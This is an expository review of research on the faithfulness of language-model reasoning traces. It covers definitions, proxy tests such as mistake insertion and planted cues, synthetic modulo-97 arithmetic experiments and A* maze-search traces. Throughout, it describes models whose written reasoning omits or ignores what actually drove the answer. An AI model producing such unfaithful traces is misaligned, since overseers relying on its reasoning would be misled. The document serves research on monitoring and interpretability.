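# Faithfulness of Reasoning Traces: Ground Truth in Synthetic Tasks and Proxy Tests in Language Models

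## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm will typically write that it needs the hypotenuse, calculate √(25 + 144) = 13, add the three sides and answer 30 cm. Models often do better on multi-step problems when they write such steps. Because the steps are readable, engineers and researchers have come to use them as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and estimated that 21.7% present a method or a safety argument that depends on the trace being such a record.

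The design of a language model does not guarantee that its reasoning trace is faithful. The model computes each new word from all the text before it, so it has both the question and the trace available when it produces the answer. It can use the trace or work from the question alone, and the text may look the same either way.

### The definition

Researchers usually start from the definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper covered explanations of language-processing systems in general, and researchers later applied its definition to reasoning traces. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will differ from the computation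 on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. It is more useful to know how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task and set of inputs. The faithfulness of a trace is then the degree to which it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

The word "reflects" is still vague. Barez and colleagues require the trace to be a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simplified account that keeps the parts that affected the answer. A trace fails this requirement if it leaves out an important cause or includes a step that could be replaced with its negation without changing the answer.

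Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put similar demands into symbols. Write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, information should travel from P through C to A, which they break down into three properties:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who knows the trace has little uncertainty left about the answer.
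- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that changing the trace changes the answer.

None of these implies the others. A trace can give sufficient grounds for the answer while the network computes the answer from the prompt, making the trace sufficient but not necessary. The answer can also depend on a trace that omits something in the prompt that mattered. Unlike the other two, necessity cannot be established by reading transcripts. Testing it requires altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

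*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) draws a related distinction between explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation to reflect how the model decided, and causal faithfulness, which also requires the prediction to depend on the written reasoning. Much of the disagreement about particular tests is about which of these a test is supposed to measure.

### Correctness, plausibility and completeness

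Faithfulness is distinct from other virtues of an explanation, such as correctness. If a network adds 5, 12 and 13, gets 32 internally, writes 32 and answers 32, the trace is wrong but, as far as it goes, faithful. Barez and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful trace with a correct answer, in which the model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then uses 13 in the next line and gets the right perimeter. The 13 came from some computation that appears nowhere in the trace. They list soundness, meaning adherence to the standards of good reasoning, among the conditions for a faithful trace, but concede that it is not a strict condition because the model can itself reason badly. This seems right, because an explanation that could be faithful only when the model was correct would be useless for diagnosing errors.

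Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reasonable-sounding explanation. If that explanation is unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with one that looked absurd. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes usefulness from both plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it decides.

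Researchers disagree about whether a trace must be complete to be faithful. Suppose the triangle question comes with a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 32 cm, and the model switches to 32 cm but writes a trace that never mentions the professor. Barez and colleagues count such an omission as a failure of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, spreads its computation over many parts, so any short narrative of it has to leave things out. In their view, an incomplete trace can still be faithful in what it includes.

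Completeness can also mean that a person could follow the trace to the model's answer without any additional reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades traces from 0 to 4 by this standard, with a full mathematical proof getting a 4. The grade is a fair measure of whether the written argument has gaps, but it doesn't show whether the network used that argument.

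### Five proxy tests

Researchers cannot directly determine what a large network computes, so they use proxy tests, which measure its behaviour instead. Four of the five common tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

In *early answering*, researchers truncate the trace, for instance after its first sentence, and prompt the model to answer immediately. If the answer differs from the one given after the full trace, the removed steps mattered, and the trace counts as faithful under this test. An unchanged answer suggests that the conclusion was already settled and the removed steps had no effect on it.

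*Mistake insertion* puts a wrong step into the trace and lets the model continue from there. If the answer changes, the test counts the trace as faithful. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original trace multiplies the two percentages and gets 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

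*Filler replacement* swaps the whole trace for meaningless tokens, such as dots, to check whether the extra text helps only by allowing the network more computation. The trace counts as faithful if the replacement changes the answer and unfaithful otherwise.

The *paraphrase test* rewords the trace while keeping its meaning. Lanham and colleagues had a second model do the rewording without access to the question, so that it could not add help of its own. The test is meant to detect traces that help the model through information hidden in word choice or punctuation, which a human reader would miss. The scoring is therefore the reverse of the other three tests, with an unchanged answer counted as faithful and a changed one as unfaithful. A weakness of this scoring is that a network that never uses its trace will also pass.

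The fifth test plants a cue in the question. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, the experimenter records the model's normal answer, picks a different option at random, and asks again with a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks that option is correct. The experimenter counts only the cases where the model switches to the suggested option. A trace is scored as faithful if it mentions the cue, and the share of traces that do is the *cue verbalization rate*. A judge, usually another language model, decides what qualifies as a mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, points out that some judges accept any reference to the cue, while stricter ones require the trace to present it as a reason for the answer.

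Lanham and colleagues designed each of their tests to rule out one way of being unfaithful, not to give a verdict on faithfulness. They wrote that they had no separate access to the model's real reasoning, and so no principled way to weigh one experiment against another. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post introducing the work, makes the same admission but adds "yet", suggesting hope that this would change. Three years later, it has not changed for ordinary language models. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) repeats that no gold metric exists without ground truth for the underlying reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun et al., 2026) studies how far the existing metrics agree and expressly does not claim to verify them. Agreement would not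 show that the metrics are correct, since two tests can share a mistake.

### What a synthetic generator does and does not supply

One way forward is to leave natural language behind for a while. A synthetic generator is a program that produces training problems, and the correct steps for solving them, by a known rule. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, use one that writes chains of arithmetic modulo 97, where counting wraps round to 0 after 96. A typical line is

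2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

with the question first, then one reasoning step, then the answer. They train small transformers from scratch on two million such lines. For every question the experimenter knows the correct trace, and can corrupt a chosen share of the steps to see what happens. Nor has the network met the problems anywhere else, which is never certain with a model that has read much of the internet.

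Faithfulness depends on how the network computes its answer, so the rule that describes the data is not enough to establish whether a trace is faithful. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with error-free training data. A network that has just written 18 − 19 can reach 96 by subtracting, using only the written step, which they call stepwise reasoning. It can also ignore the step and compute 96 afresh from 2 × 9 − 19, which they call skip-step reasoning, or it can mix the two. All of these fit the training data perfectly and produce the same trace and answer, but only stepwise reasoning makes the trace faithful.

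Telling a stepwise network from a skip-step network requires changing the written step so that it no longer matches the question. If 40 − 19 replaces 18 − 19, a stepwise network answers 21, while a skip-step network still answers 96. This check is unusually clean because the generator lets the experimenter know in advance which answer each method would give, but finding out which method the trained network uses still requires running an experiment on it.

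Experiments on modular addition, in which networks write no intermediate steps, show that a known rule does not determine how a network computes the answer. One way to add modulo 12 is to treat numbers as angles on a clock face and add the angles, and earlier work had found networks that do this. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that other networks trained on the same task use a qualitatively different method. The learned method changes sharply as the experimenters vary the network's width and the strength of its attention mechanism. This is hard to reconcile with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

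*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, despite their low-level differences. Both findings can be true, because whether two networks compute "the same thing" depends on the level of description. A claim about faithfulness therefore has to specify a level, and for a reasoning trace the natural one is the written steps. The faithfulness of the step "18 − 19" depends on whether the network uses that step, not on whether it subtracts by clock or by pizza.

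### What it takes to validate a test

We can trust a proxy test when its results match ground truth, a label for faithfulness obtained independently of the test. Such independence is hard to achieve. The check with 40 − 19 is itself a mistake insertion, so a label based on it alone cannot validate mistake insertion as a method. Jia and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They needed two models of known faithfulness to check their measures, so they ranked two models by how often the traces acknowledged a planted hint (89.4% for one, 54.3% for the other). That criterion is separate from their measures, but it is also a proxy test.

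Human annotators are another possible source of labels. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) has experts mark whether each trace is faithful, how confident they are, and which steps are at fault. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation, so they judge plausibility instead. This objection may be too sweeping for traces, since a jump from 16 to 13 is visible on the page, but it holds for a trace that reads smoothly and that the network never used.

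The faithful and unfaithful cases also need to share the same answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) re-examined the labels in FaithCoT-Bench and found that 233 of the 340 traces marked unfaithful, about 69%, end in a wrong answer. A test that only flagged wrong answers would catch all 233 and appear to detect unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid this problem by editing facts stored in a model. One edited copy stores the singer Rihanna's occupation as researcher, and another stores it as lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both answer no, but for different reasons, so the explanation that is faithful to one copy is unfaithful to the other.

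Finally, a test has to do better than chance. Its diagnosticity is how often it ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one for the same answer, and a random score would do so half the time, for a diagnosticity of 0.5. Statistical significance alone is not enough, because a significant difference can be in the wrong direction. This happened when Jia and colleagues compared two models using a measure based on the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the trace.

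Researchers have gathered evidence on the five tests in several settings, and those with more certain faithfulness labels generally resemble ordinary use less. Small models trained from scratch on generated data allow the closest experimental control. Calculations on idealised reasoners provide even more certainty, since the reasoner's method is fixed by assumption and each test's result can be worked out. Studies of edited language models and labelled traces use real models, but their labels are only as good as the edit or the annotator. Experiments that perturb natural traces or plant cues in ordinary questions study the behaviour people care about, but they have no label. Researchers try to supply one through internal measurements that intervene on the network itself, for example by blocking the path from question to answer, or by training a single reasoning step out of the model's parameters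 and checking whether its answer changes.

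## Small transformers trained on arithmetic with a known rule

The arithmetic task that Wang and colleagues designed is a stripped-down version of GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems. One GSM8K problem asks how much shorter a candle will be after burning from 1:00 PM to 5:00 PM if it melts by 2 centimetres an hour. The model solution works out 5 − 1 = 4 hours, then 2 × 4 = 8 centimetres. Without the words, this is a chain of arithmetic expressions, and the synthetic task keeps the shortest chain that still has a step between question and answer:

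a × b − c → d − c → o

The generator draws a, b and c at random from the numbers 0 to 96 and picks plus or minus for the second operator. It computes d and o modulo 97, as in 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. Below, e₁ stands for the question, e₂ for the written step and e₃ for the answer.

### Noise and training

Ordinary training text contains mistakes and ambiguous wording, which the generator imitates by corrupting some of the chains. With probability ε₁ it replaces a or b in the question with a random number, and with probability ε₂ it replaces d in the step. It works out the answer beforehand and leaves it alone. The example could therefore become

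2 × 40 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

where the step leads to the printed answer and the question does not, or

2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96

where the question leads to it and the step does not. A network that always went by the step would get about 1 − ε₂ of the answers right, and one that always went by the question would get about 1 − ε₁. By setting the two noise levels, the experimenters decide which is the better guide.

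The standard network has 3 layers, 2 attention heads and a width of 128, meaning that it represents each token with 128 values. It trains from scratch for 62,500 steps on 2,000,000 chains. With 512 chains per step, that is 16 passes through the data. Training takes about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. The network is trained to predict the next token, as language models usually are, but the objective counts only the tokens from the first arrow onwards, so the network learns to write the step and the answer without having to predict the question.

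### Two definitions of faithfulness

Let f₁ be the rule that turns a question e₁ into the correct step, and f₂ the rule that turns a step into its answer. For example, f₁(2 × 9 − 19) is 18 − 19, and f₂(18 − 19) is 96. The correct answer to the question is then f(e₁) = f₂(f₁(e₁)). The network's own versions of these rules are f̂₁(e₁), the step it writes, and f̂₂(e₁, e₂), the answer it gives for question e₁ and step e₂. Both are random because a language model outputs probabilities. Unlike f₂, f̂₂ can depend on the question as well as the step.

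The consistency-based definition compares the chain that the network writes with the correct one. If e₂′ and e₃′ are the network's step and answer, its reasoning is faithful when, for every question,

e₂′ = f₁(e₁) and e₃′ = f(e₁).

This is closer to a definition of correctness, since a network that miscalculates 2 × 9 as 17 and then answers 95 counts as unfaithful even though it followed its own step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the definition cannot separate real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation written after the fact. They also note that it covers the network's behaviour only on matching chains, which make up about one in 1.8 million of the combinations of question, step and answer that the format allows.

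The intervention-based definition covers the rest. It rests on two ideal cases, which must hold for every question e₁ and every step e₂, including steps that do not belong to the question:

- Stepwise reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) with probability 1.
- Skip-step reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁) with probability 1.

A network is perfectly faithful in this sense if it reasons step by step and writes the correct step for every question. Strictly speaking, the second condition is again about correctness.

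If 50 replaces 18 in the written step of the example, a stepwise reasoner answers 31 and a skip-step reasoner still answers 96. A mixed reasoner compares the answer computed from the question with the one computed from the step. If they match, it gives that answer, and if they differ, it spreads its probability over all 97 values, about 1% each. In symbols, f̂₂(e₁, e₂) ≈ f₂(e₂) if f(e₁) = f₂(e₂), and otherwise f̂₂(e₁, e₂) is close to uniform.

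Perfect faithfulness under the intervention-based definition implies consistency. A perfectly faithful network writes f₁(e₁), then applies f₂ to what it has written to get f₂(f₁(e₁)), the correct answer. The reverse does not hold, because skip-step and mixed reasoners can also write a correct chain for every question. They behave differently from a stepwise reasoner only when the written step does not match the question, and the consistency-based definition does not cover such chains.

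### The metrics

Each definition has two metrics. For consistency, the network writes chains for 1,000 test questions, and the *reasoning inconsistency ratios* count the cases where a wrong step precedes a right answer:

RIR₁ = #(e₂′ ≠ e₂ and e₃′ = e₃) / #(e₂′ ≠ e₂)

RIR₂ = #(e₂′ ≠ e₂ and e₃′ = e₃) / #(e₃′ = e₃)

RIR₁ is the share of wrong steps that are followed by a right answer. RIR₂ is the share of right answers that come after a wrong step. A network trained on noisy steps learns to write wrong steps at roughly the rate in its training data, so RIR₂ also depends on the noise level. Wang and colleagues therefore divide RIR₂ by the rate of wrong steps when they compare networks.

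For the intervention-based definition, they take the network's own step e₂′ and replace its first number with a random one, giving ẽ₂:

IDS = average of D_KL( f̂₂(e₁, e₂′), f̂₂(e₁, ẽ₂) )

INR = share of questions where the most probable answer is the same after e₂′ and after ẽ₂

*Interventional distribution sensitivity* (IDS) measures how much the whole distribution over answers changes. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is 0 when they are identical. The *interventional non-flip rate* (INR) measures only how often the top answer stays the same, so it amounts to mistake insertion with random mistakes. A high INR and a low IDS indicate that the step has little effect.

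The definitions determine what each ideal reasoner would score on the modulo-97 task:

| Metric | Stepwise | Skip-step | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIR₁ | 0 | 1 | about 0.01 |
| INR | about 0.01 | 1 | about 0.02 |
| IDS | large | 0 | about 4.5 |

RIR₁ and INR clearly separate skip-step reasoning from the other two modes, but they barely separate stepwise reasoning from mixed reasoning. When the step changes, a mixed reasoner stops giving its original answer, much as a stepwise reasoner does, but it doesn't switch to the answer that the new step implies.

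### The noise threshold

All three modes fit clean data, but the network trained without noise relied on the step. Its INR was 0 and its IDS was 24.7, so changing the step reliably changed the answer.

Wang and colleagues then trained a network for each combination of four levels of question noise, from 0.01 to 0.5, and eight levels of step noise, from 0.001 to 0.9. For a given ε₁, both RIR₁ and INR stay close to 0 until ε₂ passes a threshold higher than ε₁, then climb steeply. So when the step is slightly less reliable than the question, the network does not yet switch to answering from the question alone, even though that would give it a somewhat lower loss. In the blog post *emergent reasoning*, Zhong (2026), one of the study's authors, describes this as faithful reasoning that persists when ε₂ is slightly larger than ε₁.

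That description may be too generous, because an ideal mixed reasoner also scores close to 0 on both metrics. A more detailed measurement showed that the network ended up in the mixed mode with both noise levels at 0.1, which should be below the threshold. The threshold therefore marks where networks start to ignore the step, but they may have stopped relying on it alone at a lower noise level.

The exact noise level at which the sharp rise occurs is also uncertain. When Wang and colleagues generated three training sets with the same settings but different random seeds, the networks changed mode at different times and did not all end in the same mode. With another seed, the rise could therefore fall between a different pair of neighbouring noise levels, although the general pattern also appeared when they repeated the experiment modulo 83.

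### Testing the simplicity explanation

According to Wang and colleagues, a network trained on clean data uses the step because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural network training to settle on the simpler of two rules that fit the data about equally well. Getting 96 from 18 − 19 takes one operation instead of the two needed for 2 × 9 − 19.

If this is right, networks should be more likely to reason stepwise when the question is harder but the step is equally easy. The experimenters tested this with questions of the form (a + b) × c − d, where the written step still leaves only one operation to do. They kept ε₁ at 0.01, reduced the modulus to 29, and raised ε₂. As predicted, networks trained on three-operator questions tolerated more step noise before switching to skip-step reasoning than those trained on two-operator questions.

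The result fits the explanation, but the length of training could also account for it. A three-operator calculation presumably takes longer to learn, and the comparison uses networks after a fixed amount of training, so some of them may not have learned the skip-step rule yet. In other runs with noisy steps, longer training moved networks towards skip-step reasoning, so the threshold may partly reflect when training stopped.

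A further experiment asks whether the network prefers the step because it is simpler or because it stands next to the answer. Wang and colleagues swapped the two expressions in the clean data, giving chains such as

18 − 19 → 2 × 9 − 19 → 96

and changed the simple expression as before. The INR did not change, and the IDS was 26.0, against 24.7 in the original order. The network still used the simple expression, although it now came first. This is good evidence against an effect of position.

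The inconsistency ratios from the same experiment are less informative. In the results table, RIR₁ rises from 0 to 1.00 after the swap and RIR₂ from 0 to 0.99, but the accompanying text describes a drop from 1 to 0. The table must be right, since the text then explains why the swapped network should look less faithful. However, 96 pairs of numbers have a product of 18 modulo 97, and the input 18 − 19 doesn't determine which pair the generator used. Nearly all of the network's longer expressions will therefore differ from the original, even when they are mathematically valid. Choosing among the 96 pairs at random would by itself produce an RIR₂ of about 0.99.

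### How the mode changes during training

To follow a network through training, Wang and colleagues measured how far its predictions were from those of a stepwise reasoner, from those of a skip-step reasoner, and, for chains where question and step conflict, from a uniform distribution. They assigned it to whichever was closest. They used three combinations of noise:

| Question noise ε₁ | Step noise ε₂ | Accuracy from the question alone | Accuracy from the step alone | Final mode |
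|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | about 99% | about 90% | skip-step |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | about 90% | about 90% | mixed |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | about 90% | about 99% | stepwise |

The network with the noisier steps goes through every phase. It learns the format within the first 1,000 training steps, putting operators and arrows in the right places. It then reasons stepwise with about 90% accuracy, the maximum possible from the step alone. Accuracy stays the same during the mixed phase that follows, then reaches about 99% when the network switches to skip-step reasoning.

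Training rewards good probabilities as well as correct answers, which is why it can lead to a mixed phase that doesn't improve accuracy. A stepwise reasoner can't distinguish corrupt steps from sound ones, so it has to treat them all alike. A network that checks the step against the question can put almost all its probability on one answer when they agree and spread it out when they don't. It gets no more answers right, but its probabilities fit the data better.

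With equal noise, the network never left the mixed phase. Wang and colleagues first say this is because combining question and step gives the smallest loss, but that is true of an ideal combination, not the one the network learned. If both noise levels are 0.1 and the two sources conflict, each is equally likely to be the corrupt one. The best prediction then puts about 47% on the answer from the question, 47% on the answer from the step, and the remaining 5% or so on everything else. The mixed reasoner instead gives each of the 97 values about 1%. The appendix gives a better explanation, which is that the network is stuck, perhaps in a local minimum, where any small change makes the loss worse, and would need much more training to get out. A measurement of the network's distance from the best possible prediction supports this.

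The network came to rely less on the written step in settings where the step was no more reliable than the question. Where the step was more reliable, the network still reasoned stepwise after the same 62,500 training steps. These results support a narrower claim than the authors' practical lesson that prolonged training on written reasoning may make models less faithful. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) found a related pattern in models that carry out intermediate steps in hidden states instead of text. Their accuracy could improve while their answers became less responsive to edits that should have changed them.

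### The temporary rise in uncertainty

The mixed phase has a visible side effect. Prediction entropy measures how uncertain the network is about its answer, given the question and its own written step:

PE = average of −Σ p(e | e₁, e₂′) log p(e | e₁, e₂′), summed over all 97 values e

The entropy is 0 if the network is certain and about 4.6 if all the values are equally likely. Wang and colleagues found that it rises as the network enters the mixed phase, even though the training loss keeps falling. In the run that ends in skip-step reasoning, it then falls again. Most sharp drops in the loss coincide with a change of mode.

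They interpret the rise as implicit self-verification, meaning that the network checks the written step against the question without writing out the check. To look for signs of this, they compared the network's internal activity on matching and conflicting chains, using the largest value in the final layer's output at the answer position and the attention scores in the last layer. On both measures, the difference between matching and conflicting chains grows sharply around the start of the mixed phase and shrinks later.

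The behaviour is good evidence that a comparison takes place, because a network cannot become uncertain only on conflicting chains without using both the question and the step. The internal measures add less evidence than they seem to, because the network computes its probabilities directly from the final layer's output, so that output has to differ if the network is confident in one case and uncertain in the other. The experimenters also did not test whether disabling the part of the network that supposedly does the checking removes the uncertainty.

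Zhong connects the finding with the way large language models reflect on their reasoning and correct it. However, the network's output in this experiment contains no expressions of doubt and no corrected steps. In the run with the noisier steps, the network also stops making the comparison once it has learned to answer from the question, so if self-correction begins this way, something else would have to preserve it.

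The rise in entropy also depends on the size of the network. With 5 layers, training modulo 97 still ended in skip-step reasoning, but the entropy fell almost steadily. The INR dropped sharply and returned to 1 between 5,000 and 10,000 steps, which suggests that the larger network went through the earlier phases quickly. When Wang and colleagues made the task harder by raising the modulus to 113, the separate phases and the rise in entropy returned. Both also appeared with 3 layers modulo 83, and with brackets around the multiplication. The sequence of modes is therefore fairly robust, but a network may have compared the question with the step even if its entropy never rose.

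### The shortcut experiment

The last experiment is meant to imitate planted cues, such as a professor's opinion. Wang and colleagues changed the modulus to 38 and put the multiplication at the end:

(a − b) × c → d × c → o

with plus or minus as the first operator. They treat c = 0, c = 2 and c = 19 as shortcuts, on the grounds that the answer is then very likely to be 0 and the network can guess it without working out d. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, they tracked the metrics on a general test set and on a set containing only shortcut items.

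They write that INR is "consistently lower" on the shortcut items and conclude that networks rely more on skip-step reasoning there. But by their own definition, a lower INR would mean that changing the step changes the answer more often, which implies less skipping. They almost certainly meant "higher". The figure caption describes INR as a measure of unfaithfulness that becomes large early in training, and the appendix reports a higher RIR₁ and a lower IDS on the shortcut items, which both suggest that the networks use the step less.

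Even with the word corrected, the conclusion does not follow. In the chain (5 − 3) × 0 → 2 × 0 → 0, replacing the 2 in the middle step with 7 gives 7 × 0, which is still 0. A perfect stepwise reasoner therefore keeps its answer, but INR counts this as evidence that it ignored the step.

How often this happens depends only on the arithmetic. With c = 0, a random replacement never changes the answer. With c = 19, the answer depends only on whether d is odd or even, so it stays the same half the time. With c = 2, the answer can be any even number, so c = 2 is hardly a shortcut and the answer stays the same only one time in 19. A perfect stepwise reasoner would therefore have an INR of about 0.52 on the shortcut items and 0.08 on the general test set. RIR₁ has the same problem, with values of about 0.50 and 0.05, and IDS is lower on the shortcut items because the answer changes less often. Some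 runs in the appendix use a modulus of 94, where the gap in INR would be wider, at 0.51 against 0.03.

All three metrics would therefore show the reported pattern even in a network that never skipped a step. The paper does not test whether its scores exceed these baselines, so it remains unclear whether shortcuts made these networks less faithful.

The experiment only loosely imitates a planted cue. The number c appears in the step as well as in the question, so a network can use the shortcut while reading only the step. The shortcut is also always correct, because multiplying by 0 gives 0, whereas a planted cue such as a professor's opinion can be wrong.

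### What the task leaves out

The study's task has only one written step, and a 3-layer network can evidently calculate the answer without it. For many other tasks, a network needs written steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve in a single pass once the input is long enough, however it was trained. One is multiplying a long sequence of elements from a 60-element mathematical group. Small transformers trained from scratch to write down the running product solved this task at every length tested, up to 128 elements. When He and colleagues erased the written products, accuracy fell to chance.

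Full skip-step reasoning is impossible on such a task, so the switch that Wang and colleagues observed can happen only where the network can do without the step. Traces can still be unfaithful, since a network may need its trace as a whole but not use every step, or may use the steps differently from how a reader would understand them.

Wang and colleagues also trained only by next-token prediction. They leave reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, now a standard way to train reasoning models, to future work. This method rewards the final answer and does not train the model to reproduce steps from a data set, so ε₂ has no obvious equivalent and the noise threshold may not apply.

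They also did not test any language models, and they warn against applying the conclusions to policy or deployment without much broader evaluation. Zhong proposes that reasoning traces with little noise may turn pattern-matching models into causal reasoners, but says he has not tested this outside the synthetic experiments.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, ran a similar intervention on 25 existing language models. The models tracked four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a different valid one and checked whether the rest of the chain and the answer followed from the replacement. In the Qwen3 family, they did so in 16–18% of cases for the smallest models (0.6 billion parameters) and 97–100% for the largest (14 billion).

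Small models often lose track of the boxes even without an edit, so their low figures are not a sign of skip-step reasoning. Across all 25 models, the rate of following an edit had a 0.99 correlation with the accuracy of the written steps. After an edit, models returned to the correct arrangement in at most 6% of cases.

The larger models thus behave much like stepwise reasoners, but they have little alternative on this task. Without written steps, the 12 models that could do the task averaged 4.1% on problems with four or more swaps, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing. Problems with two swaps are closer to the arithmetic of Wang and colleagues, since the largest post-trained Qwen3 model solved 58% of them without written steps. Only a sixth of the problems have two swaps, so the overall rates are weak evidence about which mode a language model uses when it could solve the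 problem without its trace.

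## Models trained on traces of a known algorithm

A search algorithm can take hundreds of steps to solve a maze, whereas the arithmetic chains contain one written step each. Researchers can log the algorithm's whole run as text, train a transformer on many such logs, and use a program to check whether the traces the transformer writes are correct runs of the algorithm. They call this property trace validity. It can be measured from the finished text alone, unlike faithfulness under the intervention-based definition.

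### How a search becomes text

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, introduced the format by training transformers to imitate A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has explored. It scores each cell n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left. In a maze, h(n) is the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the goal if there were no walls. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest f from the open list, moves it to the closed list, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it works back to the start to get the path.

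The log has a "create" line for every cell that joins the open list and a "close" line for every cell that moves to the closed list. For a 3 × 3 maze with its start at (0, 2) and its goal at (1, 0), the log is

```
create 0 2 c0 c3
close  0 2 c0 c3
create 0 1 c1 c2
close  0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1
create 1 1 c2 c1
close  0 0 c2 c1
create 1 0 c3 c0
close  1 0 c3 c0
```

Each line gives the cell's coordinates, then the costs g and h, marked with a "c" to distinguish them from coordinates. After closing (0, 1), the algorithm finds two free neighbours that tie at f = 3. It explores (0, 0) first and reaches the goal from there, so (1, 1) stays on the open list. The plan then lists the cells on the path: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0).

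Lehnert and colleagues trained some models to write only the plan and others to write the log first. The models that wrote logs found optimal plans more often, even with a tenth of the training data. In one data set, A* always broke ties the same way, so each maze had exactly one correct output. The models reproduced that output exactly on more than 90% of the test mazes, though it was thousands of tokens long.

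They then fine-tuned a model on its own shorter outputs to produce Searchformer, whose logs for a box-pushing puzzle were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. They describe this as a more efficient search, but they selected outputs for being shorter and ending in an optimal plan, so a log that left out some steps would also have qualified.

### Checking the written search

Exact matching counts a correct plan after a faulty trace as a failure, so it can't show how often the two occur together. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, wrote a checker that can measure this. It reads a generated trace line by line and keeps its own open and closed lists. Each "create" line has to name a free cell next to the one closed last. Each "close" line has to name a cell with the lowest f on the open list. The trace also has to close the goal. A single violation makes the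 trace invalid.

For the first version of the study, they generated 50,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. They trained a network of about 380 million parameters from scratch on the mazes, A* logs and plans, and tested it on 1,000 mazes from each of five generators. Besides Wilson's algorithm, these were Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search, which also produce mazes without loops but with different patterns of corridors; Drunkard's Walk, which carves out cave-like spaces; and the Searchformer method, which scatters walls at random over 30–50% of the grid. A plan counts as correct if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal.

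| Test mazes | Correct plans, trained on plans only | Correct plans, trained on correct traces | Share of those plans with a valid trace | Correct plans, trained on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 35.1% | 50.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% |
| Kruskal | 35.0% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 51.9% |
| Depth-first search | 21.8% | 30.8% | 82.1% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
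| Searchformer | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.2% |

On the kind of maze used in training, 4.8% of correct plans came after an invalid trace. The share was 17.9% on depth-first mazes and 96% on Drunkard's Walk mazes, but the last figure is based on only 25 correct plans.

A later version of the paper adds models trained on 500,000 mazes. One of them was trained on Searchformer-style mazes, and when it was tested on new mazes of that kind, 18.9% of its correct plans followed an invalid trace. On the other four kinds of maze, the share was between 7% and 15%. Stechly and colleagues also ran their checker on Lehnert and colleagues' models and again found many correct plans after invalid traces.

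They conclude that validity and correctness are only loosely connected, which seems too strong for this model. Its plan accuracy, validity and error counts, pooled over the five test sets, imply that it gave a correct plan after 10 or 11% of invalid traces and 83–97% of valid ones. (The range depends on how the validity figures treat plans that don't match their trace.) Validity therefore predicts a correct plan well here.

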